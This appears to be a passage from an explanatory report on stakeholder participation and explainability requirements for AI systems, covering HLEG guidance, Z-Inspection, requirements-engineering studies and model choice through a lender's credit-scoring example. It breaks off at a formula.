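The HLEG suggests a role for each level of the organisation, from the board to daily operations. The right-hand column applies these roles to the lender.

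| Level | Role suggested by the HLEG | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Management and board | Evaluate AI systems, decide on critical concerns, involve workers and others affected | Decides whether to score applicants at all |
| Compliance, legal or corporate responsibility | Monitor the use of the assessment list and keep internal policies up to date | Revises the lending policy when the law changes |
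| Product and service development | Assess products with the list and log the results | Assesses the model before each release |
| Quality assurance | Check the results and escalate bad ones | Reports a failed fairness test to the board |
| Human resources | Recruit a mix of skills and backgrounds, and train staff | Teaches officers to question a score |
| Procurement | Check the AI products that the organisation buys | Examines any scoring software from a vendor |
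| Daily operations | Use the list in everyday work and document the outcomes | Records each retraining |

A small lender will have to combine some of these roles, but it should keep quality assurance separate from development, because people are poor judges of their own work. The larger gap is that no role in the table includes talking to applicants. Only the top row mentions people affected by the system, and its example is workers.

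The HLEG also uses weaker language here than in most of its other requirements. It says that consulting stakeholders whom the system may affect is "advisable" and that asking for regular feedback after release is "beneficial", whereas it says that AI systems "must" guarantee privacy. ALTAI asks whether the organisation considered a mechanism for participation, so a lender that considered one and rejected it could answer yes. The European Commission's summary of the Guidelines is firmer, stating that AI systems should involve relevant stakeholders throughout their life cycle.

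Data protection law goes further in one respect. Gavornik and colleagues point out that an organisation required to carry out a data protection impact assessment must also seek the views of the people whose data it processes, or of their representatives. The General Data Protection Regulation limits this duty to cases where it is "appropriate", which leaves the lender some room to avoid it.

### Finding and ranking the people affected

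The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), sets out a useful order of work. The organisation first agrees on a purpose with the people it wants to involve. It then deals with their worries, decides when, whom and how to engage, and finally shows what difference they made. The purpose needs to be more specific than "consult stakeholders". For example, the lender might want to find out which reliable borrowers its rules for stable income and arrears misjudge.

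To find the people affected, the team can follow one application from the advertisement to the last repayment and ask at each step who supplies data, who acts on the result and who bears the consequences. This will identify people who never use the system. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, calls them "impacted non-users" and gives the example of students whom England's exam regulator used a system to grade. For the lender, they include guarantors and the family members who would have lived in the house. People who gave up on the online form are easy to miss because they do not appear in any log.

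Gavornik and colleagues extended ALTAI to help with this step. They divide stakeholders into direct ones, who design, use or manage the system, and indirect ones, whom it affects less immediately but sometimes just as severely. They then place each group on a matrix by how much benefit or harm the organisation can foresee for it, and by how aware of or sensitive to these effects the group is. Awareness matters because an applicant who does not know that a model scored her is unlikely to complain.

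The lender should add a measure of power to the matrix, which lacks one. The figures in the table below are invented, and 5 is the highest value.

| Group | Exposure to harm | Power over the system | How to involve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with irregular pay | 5 | 1 | Interviews, then co-design of the income rule |
| People who cannot complete the form | 4 | 1 | Workshop with a disability organisation |
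| Guarantors and family members | 3 | 1 | Interviews arranged by a debt advice charity |
| Credit officers | 3 | 2 | Worker consultation and workshops |
| Credit bureau | 1 | 4 | Regular meetings |
| Sales department | 1 | 4 | Existing internal meetings |

The lender can sort the groups by exposure and, where two are equal, start with the less powerful one, because a powerful group such as the sales department will make itself heard anyway. Since the lender's own staff would set these scores, it would be sensible to have a debt adviser score the groups separately and then discuss any large differences.

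The extension also includes a risk table, which lists each risk with its likelihood, its impact, the groups it affects most and a countermeasure. For a facial recognition system, Gavornik and colleagues rated the risk that people would have no way to avoid recognition at 5 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The people captured by the cameras were the most affected, and the countermeasure was a separate entrance. For the risk that operators would rely too much on the system, the countermeasure was training. A team can also use such a table to see whom to ask whether a countermeasure would work.

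### Methods and records

Interviews suit private subjects such as debt, which few applicants will discuss in front of strangers. Workshops are better for disagreements because an officer and a debt adviser can question each other directly, but a confident speaker can dominate. In co-design, participants work on the design itself, for example by drafting the rule for stable income with the programmers. Officers should be able to speak through their representatives as well as individually, since an officer may not want to tell her manager that she ignores the score.

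A panel is a standing group that can follow a system for years. Amsterdam used one for Smart Check, an algorithm that helped city staff decide which welfare applications to investigate further. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the algorithm showed which data had led it to flag an application. During development, the welfare department sought advice from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The city piloted the algorithm in 2023, after three years of research and development, and the council ended in 2024. A lender that relies on a panel to monitor its model should decide in advance who would take over if the panel closed.

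Whatever the method, the lender needs a record of what it asked, what participants requested, what it changed, and who refused a request and why. Suppose it interviews applicants it rejected under its rule requiring twelve months of regular pay. Two of them returned from parental leave eight months ago, and the program treated the leave as a gap in their income. The lender changes the rule to stop counting parental leave as a gap. If this raises the share of women with a stable income from 75% to 79%, and 90% of that group are still free of arrears, the lender will approve 71.1% of women instead of 67.5%. The approval rate for men was 72%. A test of approval rates could have shown the difference between men and women, but the lender learned the reason for part of it from the interviews.

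The same applicants ask the lender to stop using credit bureau reports, which sometimes contain mistakes. The lender refuses because it has no other way to check for arrears, but it agrees to show applicants the bureau's entry before scoring them, so they can dispute it. The lender records both answers and sends them to the people who asked. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, likewise recommends in *Implement inclusive and transparent feedback mechanisms for stakeholders* that organisations keep working feedback into system updates and tell stakeholders what they did with it.

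### Participation in each phase

| Phase | Who takes part | Decision they can influence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Applicants with irregular pay, debt advisers, officers, lawyers | Whether to score applicants, for what purpose, and how to define the inputs | An agreed purpose and system requirements, each with its origin |
| Design | Officers, applicants, a disability organisation, designers | What the screen, form and refusal letter look like, and how to contest a refusal | Mock-ups and a list of accepted and refused requests |
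| Implementation | Programmers, officers, the credit bureau | How to treat missing or disputed data | Revised input rules and notes on the data |
| Evaluation | Officers and applicants who did not help with the design, the panel, an auditor | Whether the system is ready for release | A test report and a signed review |
| Deployment | The panel, officers, complaints staff, newly affected groups | Whether to repair, retrain or withdraw the model | A complaints log and published answers |

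Participants have the most influence in the first row, because the lender can still decide not to build the system. Evaluation needs new participants, since anyone who helped design a screen already knows how to read it. The earlier participants should still take part in the final review. CSIRO's *Monitor and evaluate during deployment* (2023) recommends a review and sign-off by stakeholders, particularly if their input led to significant changes, and says that newly affected groups should take part in monitoring and retraining. For example, if the lender starts advertising to students, it should add some to the panel.

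### What companies do in practice

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) found that commercial developers rarely work this way. They first reviewed 56 guidance documents, including the Guidelines, from 29 organisations: 11 multi-stakeholder, 8 intergovernmental, 4 civil society and 6 governmental. They excluded guidance from companies to compare non-commercial expectations with commercial practice. From the passages on participation, they derived five expected benefits.

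They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, 99 of whom they recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on, so that they would report experiences rather than ideals. Finally, the researchers interviewed ten respondents for 56 to 81 minutes each and estimated how far current practice could deliver each benefit.

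| Expected benefit | Organisations that expect it, out of 29 | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the social context | 26 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, for a limited group |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, for a limited group |

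The estimates are the researchers' own judgements, but the survey answers are consistent with them. Companies mostly involved people to make a better product. 58% of respondents named understanding stakeholders' needs as a reason and 48% named usability, while only 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected. Typical end-users took part in 58% of the projects. About 32% of respondents expected their system to affect non-users, but only 11% involved any. Similarly, 28% expected it to affect the general public, but only 4% involved members of the public.

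Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve non-users when they expected their system to affect them. Of the respondents who expected an effect, 14% involved non-users, compared with 9% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that impact and involvement were independent. This goes too far, because the 14% represents six of 42 respondents, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference. Even so, the other 36 involved no non-users despite expecting their system to affect them.

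Participation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after a company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had chosen their system's objective together with users or affected non-users. Eight saw potential conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what participation might reveal. One reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press.

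In regulated industries such as the lender's, legal or compliance teams took part in 59% of projects, compared with 29% in other industries. Affected non-users took part in 17% and 5% respectively, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the link between regulation and their involvement is less certain.

The sample was 82% male and 84% European, and may over-represent people who care about participation, so practice elsewhere could be worse. A quarter of the respondents had worked on AI for less than a year and may not have known about consultations held before they joined. To reduce confusion, Kallina and colleagues suggest using two separate terms. "Participatory development" must include affected non-users and groups at risk, while "expert involvement" means consulting specialists who do not represent these people.

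### A Z-Inspection assessment

In Z-Inspection, specialists from several disciplines assess an AI system against the HLEG's principles and key requirements. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) applied this process to XPRS, a prototype from Seoul National University. A polygenic risk score combines the small effects of many genetic variants into a single number, in this case for the risk of type 2 diabetes. XPRS shows doctors and patients which genes raised or lowered a person's score.

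The team first described scenarios in which people might use the tool, including the expectations of everyone involved. Three working groups then examined these scenarios separately to avoid influencing one another. One covered ethics, law and human rights, another healthcare, and the third technology. Each group wrote a report in its own words, received comments from the others and only then matched its concerns to the HLEG's terms. One concern was whether people could choose not to learn their genetic risk, which the ethics group linked to autonomy, privacy, explainability and communication. Because the specialists started from the scenarios rather than a checklist, they could also raise problems that fit none of the HLEG's headings.

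The developers hoped that charts of genes and variants would help doctors talk to patients. The healthcare group found that such an explanation could be correct but useless in a consultation, because doctors have little time and the charts might frighten or falsely reassure patients. It asked for separate explanations for doctors and patients, with clear statements of uncertainty and, where relevant, the risk factors a patient can change. It also wanted the developers to specify who would use the score, at what point in a patient's care and for which decisions. Both the healthcare and technology groups worried about patients who differ from the Korean and Japanese populations in the training data.

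According to Beuthan and colleagues, the discussions reinforced the view that explanations should be a design objective from the start. This changed what the developers should aim for, but nobody had yet tested whether XPRS improves conversations between doctors and patients. The technology group judged the tool not ready for clinical use. The listed working group members are academics and other professionals, so this counts as expert involvement in Kallina and colleagues' terms, and a lender that copied the process would still have to talk to applicants.

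The ethics group also tried HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance, and the OECD lists stakeholder engagement among the method's stages. Because time and experts were limited, the group used AI to draft answers to HUDERIA's risk questions. The drafts included some points the group had missed, but many were too general and needed substantial expert review. A lender could prepare for interviews this way, but should not treat generated answers as applicants' views.

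A full Z-Inspection takes considerable effort. *To explain or not to explain?* describes an earlier assessment of a clinical decision support system, for which the organisers held four online workshops with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) reports that the process has brought healthcare systems closer to ethical principles and increased stakeholders' trust, but bases this on work by Roberto Zicari and colleagues. Zicari also led the diabetes project, so evidence from people with no connection to the method would be useful.

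### Objections to participation

A company can hold and advertise a workshop without changing anything as a result, which ECNL and SocietyInside's *Practical Framework for Meaningful Stakeholder Engagement in AI development* calls "participation washing". The framework proposes minimum conditions for engagement. Most consultations would not meet the standard in Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023), which says that the people most likely to be affected by a system should have influence over its design and deployment, including decision-making power.

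The lender could meet it for some decisions, for example by giving the panel the final say on the wording of refusal letters. It is unlikely to let the panel set the approval threshold, because it bears the losses when borrowers default. For the decisions it keeps, it can publish its record of requests and answers. Publishing the record gives applicants no power, but a long list of refused requests would at least make it obvious if the consultation were a token exercise.

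A handful of participants do not represent everyone affected, even if they are chosen at random. If 2% of applicants use a screen reader, a random panel of 15 has about a 74% chance (0.98^15) of including none of them. The lender therefore has to recruit people from small groups deliberately, and should not use the panel to estimate how common a problem is. Interviews are better at uncovering problems. If one in five refused applicants has a particular problem, ten interviewees chosen at random from that group will include at least one person with the problem about 89% of the time. The lender can then use its loan records to count how many others the problem affects.

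Cost is an obstacle to participation, especially for a company whose competitors skip it. Tech Policy Press' *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI* argues that recommendations have to take into account that private developers are trying to reach the market before their rivals. A company can, however, match its effort to the stakes. Ten interviews and a workshop would be reasonable for a model that refuses home loans, but too much for one that only sorts incoming applications. Early participation may also save money by preventing a late redesign. Beuthan and colleagues expect such savings if developers define users and limits at the outset, but they did not measure any. For a lender, the income rule is at least much cheaper to change before the model has been trained on it.

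Sometimes participants want incompatible things. Developers can resolve some of these conflicts by giving each group its own solution, as with the separate explanations for doctors and patients, but others remain. Applicants with old arrears want the lender to ignore those arrears, while other borrowers may have to pay higher interest if more loans fail. A workshop will not settle this conflict, and the lender should not pretend that a vote among 15 people has done so. Management has to decide, and participants can help it see who would be worse off under each option.

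Much of the practice that Kallina and colleagues found fits the objection that participation comes too late to matter, which is a reason to start earlier. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the panellist Dillahunt described sharing decisions with community members from the outset instead of asking for their input after the key decisions have been made. In Dillahunt's experience, early involvement makes developers much more likely to anticipate harms. Applicants cannot easily comment on a system that does not exist, but the lender can show them a paper refusal letter and a few invented cases, and ask which decisions seem wrong and what they would do next. After the model's release, participants can still find faults and improve the letters, but they will have little chance of persuading the lender not to score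 applicants at all.

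## Specifying what the system must explain

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused has not yet given the lender's developers a requirement they can build or test. The Guidelines add only a little detail. The HLEG wants people to be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever an AI system has a significant impact on their lives, and the explanation should be timely and adapted to the recipient's expertise. tcworld's *Documenting trustworthy AI* repeats the HLEG's three examples of recipients: a layperson, a regulator and a researcher.

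Two testers could read the same refusal letter and disagree about whether it meets this standard. A letter that helps the applicant prepare a new application may be useless for disputing a mistake, so its suitability depends on what she wants to do with it. "Timely" could mean on the day of the refusal, or before the seller of a house finds another buyer. The credit officer fits none of the HLEG's examples, because she is an expert in lending but may know nothing about machine learning.

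The standard becomes testable once the team has specified who receives the explanation, which decision it covers, what the recipient will use it for, what it contains, what form it takes, when it arrives, and what result counts as a pass (the acceptance criterion). Recipients usually use an explanation to contest a decision, oversee the system, debug it or audit it.

### A template and what it leaves out

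Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out and writing down what a system must do. In 2019, Köhl and colleagues gave the field its first definition of an explainability requirement, under which a system must be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to one aspect of the thing to be explained. Two years later, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith added the explainer, the person or thing that gives the explanation.

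In *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022) turned the later definition into a sentence template. To see how organisations would fill it in, they analysed the published AI ethics guidelines of nine professional services and software firms, five consumer businesses and two public bodies, most of them Finnish. Of these 16, 14 had a guideline on transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it. Seven organisations wanted to explain their AI to customers and four to users, but only one mentioned developers. The things to explain included the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, data and limitations. Only two organisations addressed who or what should do the explaining.

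Ten of the organisations gave reasons for being transparent, and five of them named trust. The reasons that Balasubramaniam and colleagues report do not include helping people contest a decision, which is one of the HLEG's reasons for explicability. The researchers caution that published guidelines do not necessarily reflect what an organisation does.

For the lender, the template would read, "As a refused applicant, I want to get an explanation of my score from the refusal letter when I receive the decision." A letter stating only that a computer had calculated the score from her application could satisfy this. The template adapts the user story, a format that agile software teams use for functional requirements, but omits the "so that" clause at the end. The lender can restore it by adding, "so that I can find and dispute a mistake."

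*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of explanation and keeps purpose in its own. It defines an explanation as information that helps a person who represents a target group understand something in a given context and with a given goal. It also proposes requiring the information to be correct, because otherwise a convincing but false reason for a refusal would count as an explanation.

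Leue and colleagues also distinguish the context of an event from the context of its explanation. In their example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and only later receives a notification about it on his phone. Similarly, the officer confirms a refusal with the file open, but the applicant reads the letter days later without the file at hand. The letter therefore has to name the documents it relies on.

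### Three requirements for the loan example

The table below lists three requirements for the lender's two-input model, which approves applicants who score at least 0.6. The pass marks are invented.

| | Refused applicant | Credit officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Her own refusal | The case on the screen | All decisions in one year |
| Purpose | Find and dispute a mistake, or learn what to change | Decide whether to confirm or overrule | Find out whether the lender treats groups differently, and why |
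| Content | The smallest set of changed answers that would have led to approval; the document behind each answer; how to dispute it | Both answers, their source documents, the score, and the score that other answers would have given | All four scores, every version of the input rules, and the answers and results for each group |
| Form | One page in plain language, readable with a screen reader | A panel next to the application, with links to the documents | A data file without names, and a written description |
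| Moment | With the refusal | After the officer has noted her own view and before she confirms | Within five working days of a request |
| Acceptance criterion | The listed changes always raise the score to at least 0.6, and 24 of 30 test readers find a planted mistake and say how to dispute it | In 40 test cases, officers catch at least 8 of 10 wrong inputs and overrule no more than 2 of the 30 correct cases | An auditor recomputes the approval rates without the developers' help and finds the source of any difference |

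Writing the applicant's requirement precisely shows that some applicants would have needed more than one change to be approved. An applicant with a stable income and arrears scores 0.5, and clearing the arrears would have raised her score to 0.8, which is enough for approval. An applicant with neither a stable income nor a clean record scores 0.2. A stable income alone would have raised his score to 0.5 and a clean record alone to 0.3, and neither is enough. If the requirement were that "the letter names one change that would have led to approval", the lender could meet it for the first applicant but not for the second. Asking for "the smallest set of changes" covers both.

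The officer's criterion has two numbers because she could meet a target for catching wrong inputs by overruling every case. She would catch all ten, but she would also reject 30 good scores.

The auditor needs figures that would mean little to a single applicant. Once the lender stops counting parental leave as a gap in income, it approves 72% of men and 71.1% of women. Men and women do not differ in arrears, so the auditor can attribute the whole difference in approval rates to the income rule.

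None of the three explanations can replace another. The officer's panel gives the applicant more detail than she needs and no way to dispute it. The auditor's file arrives far too late for the officer. A programmer debugging the model needs different information, mainly the log entries and version numbers that the lender already stores for traceability.

Navarro, Lavalle and colleagues present a diagram language for requirements like these in *Requirements Modeling and Elicitation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on i*. It has separate symbols for end-users, who operate the system, and recipients, who are affected by its use, so a team that draws only the officer can see that the applicant is missing. It also includes indicators that can serve as acceptance criteria. One requires identical explanations for identical cases, which the lender can test easily. Another requires similar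 explanations for similar cases, which suits the lender less well. Applicants with eleven and twelve months of regular pay are nearly alike, but the income rule separates them, so accurate explanations of their results must differ.

### Why explainability counts as a quality

Engineers distinguish functional requirements, such as "the system sends a refusal letter", from non-functional or quality requirements, such as "the system responds within two seconds". They usually treat explainability as a non-functional requirement because, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), it constrains how developers build a system instead of specifying one thing that the system does.

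The explainability of the lender's system depends on the type of model, the wording of the input rules, what the log stores and how officers record their reasons, so no single piece of code could provide it. Explainability also affects other qualities. A detailed explanation can increase trust and understanding, but can also overload the reader and clutter the screen. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found 57 quality aspects that explainability can affect positively or negatively.

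Explainability may be neglected if a team classifies it as a quality, because agile teams often give non-functional requirements low priority. Sporsem and colleagues warn against this, although they call the requirements they discovered non-functional in one part of their paper and functional in another. A team can avoid the problem by specifying both the quality and the functions that help to achieve it. For example, the quality could be "refused applicants can find a mistake in their case", and one function could be "the letter names the document behind each answer". If the team specifies only the function, it can build a letter that names every document but that applicants can't understand.

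### Six activities from the literature and interviews

Developing such requirements involves elicitation (finding out what people need), specification (writing it down precisely), and validation (checking that the written requirement matches the need). Chazette and colleagues recommend six activities, four of which belong to the requirements phase.

The team begins by defining a vision, which includes deciding whether explanations are worth providing at all. It then analyses the stakeholders to find out who needs which explanations. In the back-end analysis, it examines whether the planned or existing algorithm can supply them, and whether people need explanations of single decisions or of the whole model. If the planned model cannot produce the reasons that applicants want, the lender can still choose another. In the trade-off analysis, the team weighs explainability against other qualities,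 such as ease of use. Explainability design takes place in the design phase, when the team decides the wording, timing and presentation of the explanations. Finally, the team evaluates whether people understand the system.

Chazette and colleagues also recommend mental models, which are descriptions of how someone thinks a system works. The designers write down their own understanding, and the team later compares it with what users believe. If applicants wrongly think the lender scores them by postcode, for example, the explanation has failed to correct that belief, even if every sentence in it is true.

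The six activities came from a review of 79 papers. The researchers then interviewed 19 professionals from seven companies, each of whom designed a development process for an explainable self-driving car. For requirements work, 14 of the 19 suggested interviews and eight suggested observing users. For design, 16 suggested simple prototypes such as paper sketches.

Overall, the professionals' suggestions matched the literature, but this is weak confirmation. The researchers had given them a list of practices that included the ones from the review, and the car was hypothetical. All 19 also worked in agile teams, so their unanimous preference for an iterative process is unsurprising. The study supports the activities as a sensible checklist, but nobody had yet used them to build a system.

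### When users cannot say what they need

Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian project team that had built a model to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The researchers interviewed the developers eight times, observed ten of their meetings and spent 73 hours with the clinicians. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. To limit the system's effect on treatment, the hospital allowed the team to show a prediction only after the clinicians had made their own decision.

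The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of the model, and had already tried several methods for producing them, without satisfying results. Even mock-ups did not help the clinicians say what they needed, because they could not picture the system and had real patients to think about. The team then showed them the prediction without an explanation, hoping this would prompt questions.

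The clinicians did not ask for an explanation of the first infant's result, because they agreed with the model. In the second infant, they saw slightly worrying signs, but the model estimated the risk at 1%. One of them asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. Soon afterwards, the developers watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant by replaying the same ten seconds of video until they all saw the sign, mostly without describing it.

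The team therefore designed a graph with a separate risk estimate for every five seconds of video. For the third infant, the overall risk was 8%, but the estimates rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and found a clenched fist, which, without other signs, they considered a coincidence. For the eighth infant, the model estimated a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and further assessed the infant's movements. They still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

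The clinicians had wanted to check the prediction against their own judgement more than to see how the model worked. Sporsem and colleagues use the term "evaluative requirements" for what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with it, so that they can compare the system's output with their own assessment. The idea draws on Tim Miller's proposal that systems should present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one and defending it. The graph only partly did this, since the system still gave a single overall risk.

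The requirement for the credit officer is evaluative in the same sense. She notes her own view, sees the score, and can then open the payslips and the credit bureau report to find out where her view and the score differ. If she saw the score first, she might have no independent view to compare it with.

Evaluative requirements also have drawbacks. Checking takes time, which will disappoint a manager who bought the system to process applications faster. Sporsem and colleagues also warn of an illusion of understanding. Clinicians who find a clenched fist where the graph rises may assume that the model reacted to the fist, although the graph doesn't show this. When the model's assessment of the eighth infant differed from hers, one clinician first asked what she had missed, which may be a healthy response or the start of too much deference.

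The evidence comes from one clinic. Two of the paper's four authors were also participants in the study, and one of them may profit if the system reaches the market. The researchers studied whether the clinicians trusted and used the predictions, but not whether the graph made their assessments more accurate. The study is a good reason for the lender to try the same approach with its officers, but it does not show that they will make better decisions.

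A 2025 comparison by Obaidi and colleagues found interviews more efficient than focus groups and surveys for eliciting explanation needs. It did not include observation, so its finding is compatible with this case. The lender could interview applicants, who can usually say which parts of a letter confused them, and observe experienced officers, who may judge a file by habits they have never put into words. It should not copy a list of needs from another product, since *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) reports that these needs vary between types of software.

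### Explainability-by-Design

Once the lender knows what people need, it has to turn those needs into sentences that its software can produce. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-phase method for this: requirement analysis, technical design and validation.

In the first phase, a domain expert, such as a lawyer, lists every explanation that the law or the business requires. Each entry needs at least the minimum content and a sample text. In one example, a bank refuses an applicant a credit card. The audience is the applicant, and the minimum content is the fact that the decision was automated and the main data behind it. In the sample text, the bank tells her that a scoring system used her application and a credit score from an agency.

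The engineers then work backwards from the sample text. They model an audit trail that will contain every fact the text mentions, write queries that retrieve those facts, build sentence plans with gaps for them, and set up a separate service that fills the gaps. The same plan can produce "your credit score" for the applicant and "the borrower's credit score" for bank staff. Huynh and colleagues chose fixed sentence plans over generative AI because a legally required explanation must not contain false statements.

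Working backwards is the most useful part of the method for the lender. If the refusal letter must give the date of the credit bureau's report, the log has to store that date, and the team learns this before it builds the log. In the trials, engineers still had to revise earlier work 13 times, in some cases because the audit trail lacked information needed for a sentence.

The researchers tried the technical phase on simulated credit card decisions and on simulated school admissions.

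| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requirements | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Estimated working days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The credit card figure includes some of the work on the reusable service, so a second project would probably take closer to two hours per sentence. Both figures are estimates based on the dates when engineers saved their work. They leave out the legal analysis and the connection to a real decision system. The engineers were three of the paper's authors and already knew the method well.

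A sentence can meet its written requirement and still be of little use. The sample text lists the data the bank used when it refused an applicant, but not which of it counted against her, so she could not use that text alone to contest the decision. Another sentence in the trial lists the records that had an impact on her score. The query behind it collects the credit records from which the decision derives, so the result shows that the system used them but not how much each one mattered. To show how much each record mattered, the lender needs a readable model or an added explanation method.

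Huynh and colleagues report overwhelmingly positive feedback on the explanations from twelve people, eight of whom worked for a credit reference agency and four for a school admissions team. The group did not include the refused applicants and disappointed parents who would receive the explanations.

### The whole requirements process at Daimler Truck

Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026), in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, report that research on explainability requirements has concentrated on elicitation and analysis and paid less attention to specification and validation. The AI specialists they interviewed handled explainability ad hoc. Their process, OpenUPExp, is meant to connect the steps from the first vision to the specification, but so far only two specialists have assessed it, and they assessed only the first part.

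Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, followed the same requirements through all three steps. Eight practitioners at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck worked on a driver-assistance feature they knew from their company. In each step, they split into three groups, and each group used a different established technique while thinking aloud. The researchers and participants merged the results into one document before the next step.

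During elicitation, the practitioners could not agree on what an explanation was. The brainstorming group drifted towards more familiar and measurable subjects, such as performance and safety. During specification, those who wrote requirements in structured sentences did not know how to make them measurable, and those who drew use case diagrams had no place in them for acceptance criteria. During validation, the practitioners often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. The group that checked legal compliance struggled with abstract legal terms and had no lawyer to ask.

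Habiba and colleagues conclude that the problems accumulate, because a vague idea in the first step produces a vague requirement in the second, which nobody can validate in the third. This is plausible and fits what happened at each step. The results are preliminary, and they cannot show which technique is best because only two or three people used each one. The participants were engineers and researchers, so no driver was there to say what an explanation should achieve. The lender could reduce the risk of vague requirements by writing the acceptance criterion during elicitation, while the applicant or officer who stated the need is still present.

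### DIN SPEC 91528

DIN (2024), the German standards institute, found that the Guidelines, the AI Act and several technical standards, like the practitioners, lack a common vocabulary. They also differ considerably in what they say organisations should disclose to be transparent. To address this, DIN started a project that produced DIN SPEC 91528, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), a free 78-page document published in English in August.

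The specification is built around eight guiding questions: what content, why, which impact, who from, who to, how, when in the life cycle, and which context. Each has a list of categories to choose from. DIN's project description mentions the origin, amount and labelling of data, and whether the developers kept training and test data apart. A company can use the questions to collect the transparency requirements of one regulation, set up an internal process or document a single system. The worked examples include the AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems, a skin diagnosis app and a robot that assembles products with people.

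For the lender, the questions cover nearly everything in the three requirements above. "Who from" is a useful addition because the team must then decide whether the model's developers, the credit bureau or the officer must supply a piece of information. Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues (2026) also describe transparency as a means of letting people make informed decisions about a system and its results, which is a reason to include the question "why". No guiding question covers the acceptance criterion, so a lender could answer all eight and still not know how many applicants have to understand the letter.

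The specification also has less authority than a full standard. DIN used a fast procedure that requires at least three organisations, which need not represent different interests, and it published no draft for public comment. The founding group included research institutes, testing companies, a federal security office and Deutsche Bank, but no consumer or debt advice organisation. For common terms, a lender can also use the international standard ISO/IEC 12792, which covers the same subject and has been available in German since July 2026 as DIN's *Information technology* (2026). The lender cannot learn from either document what its applicants find confusing, so it still has to show some of them a draft refusal letter.

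## Choosing a model and an explanation method when requirements conflict

The lender's draft refusal letter has blanks for the reasons, and the lender's developers have to decide during design how the software will fill them. They choose the model first because it limits what any explanation method can do. Bitkom advises organisations to set the degree of explainability by use case, impact and stakeholder group, so the lender will probably need several explanation methods for one model. Providing explanations can reduce accuracy, privacy or commercial secrecy, and the Guidelines contain a procedure for deciding such conflicts.

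### What each option computes

| Option | Takes in | Computes | Returns | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Training data | A formula, tree or set of rules short enough to read | The whole model and the exact calculation for any case | Auditors and developers who check general behaviour |
| Shapley attribution | A model, one case and a baseline case | The average change in the score as each input switches from its baseline value to its actual value | One number per input | Applicants who want the main reasons; officers who check a score |
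| Local surrogate | A model, one case and a way of altering it | A simple formula fitted to the scores of altered copies | Approximate weights near that case | Developers who explore a model they can only query |
| Counterfactual | A model, one case and a list of inputs that may change | The smallest change that reverses the decision | One or more sets of changes | Applicants who want to dispute a mistake or apply again |
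| Examples | Past cases and a measure of similarity | The most similar past cases | Those cases and their outcomes | Officers who compare the score with their own view |
| Language model's own account | A case, an output and a request for reasons | Likely next words | Fluent text | Staff who need a draft to check |

One family of interpretable models, generalised additive models, adds up one curve per input, so a credit expert can look at the curve for debt on its own and judge whether it makes sense. Some versions also have terms for pairs of inputs. In that form, the lender's two-input model is a single line:

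score = 0.2 + 0.3 × (stable income) + 0.1 × (no arrears) + 0.2 × (both)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The last term accounts for how the two inputs reinforce each other. Without it, an applicant who fits both descriptions would score 0.6 and only just get the loan.

With real data, an additive model's terms can become too complicated to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that practitioners cannot check the pair terms of popular additive models against what they know about the subject, because the contours are irregular and fluctuate sharply. Koike allows each pair term only one simple shape, a hill that can slope differently on each side. On six datasets, this restricted model matched the accuracy of standard additive models and approached that of models with unrestricted pair terms. Belonging to an interpretable family therefore doesn't guarantee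 that a model is readable. The lender can check by printing the curves and asking a credit officer what they mean.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the difference between two scores. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the standard formula for the share of input i:

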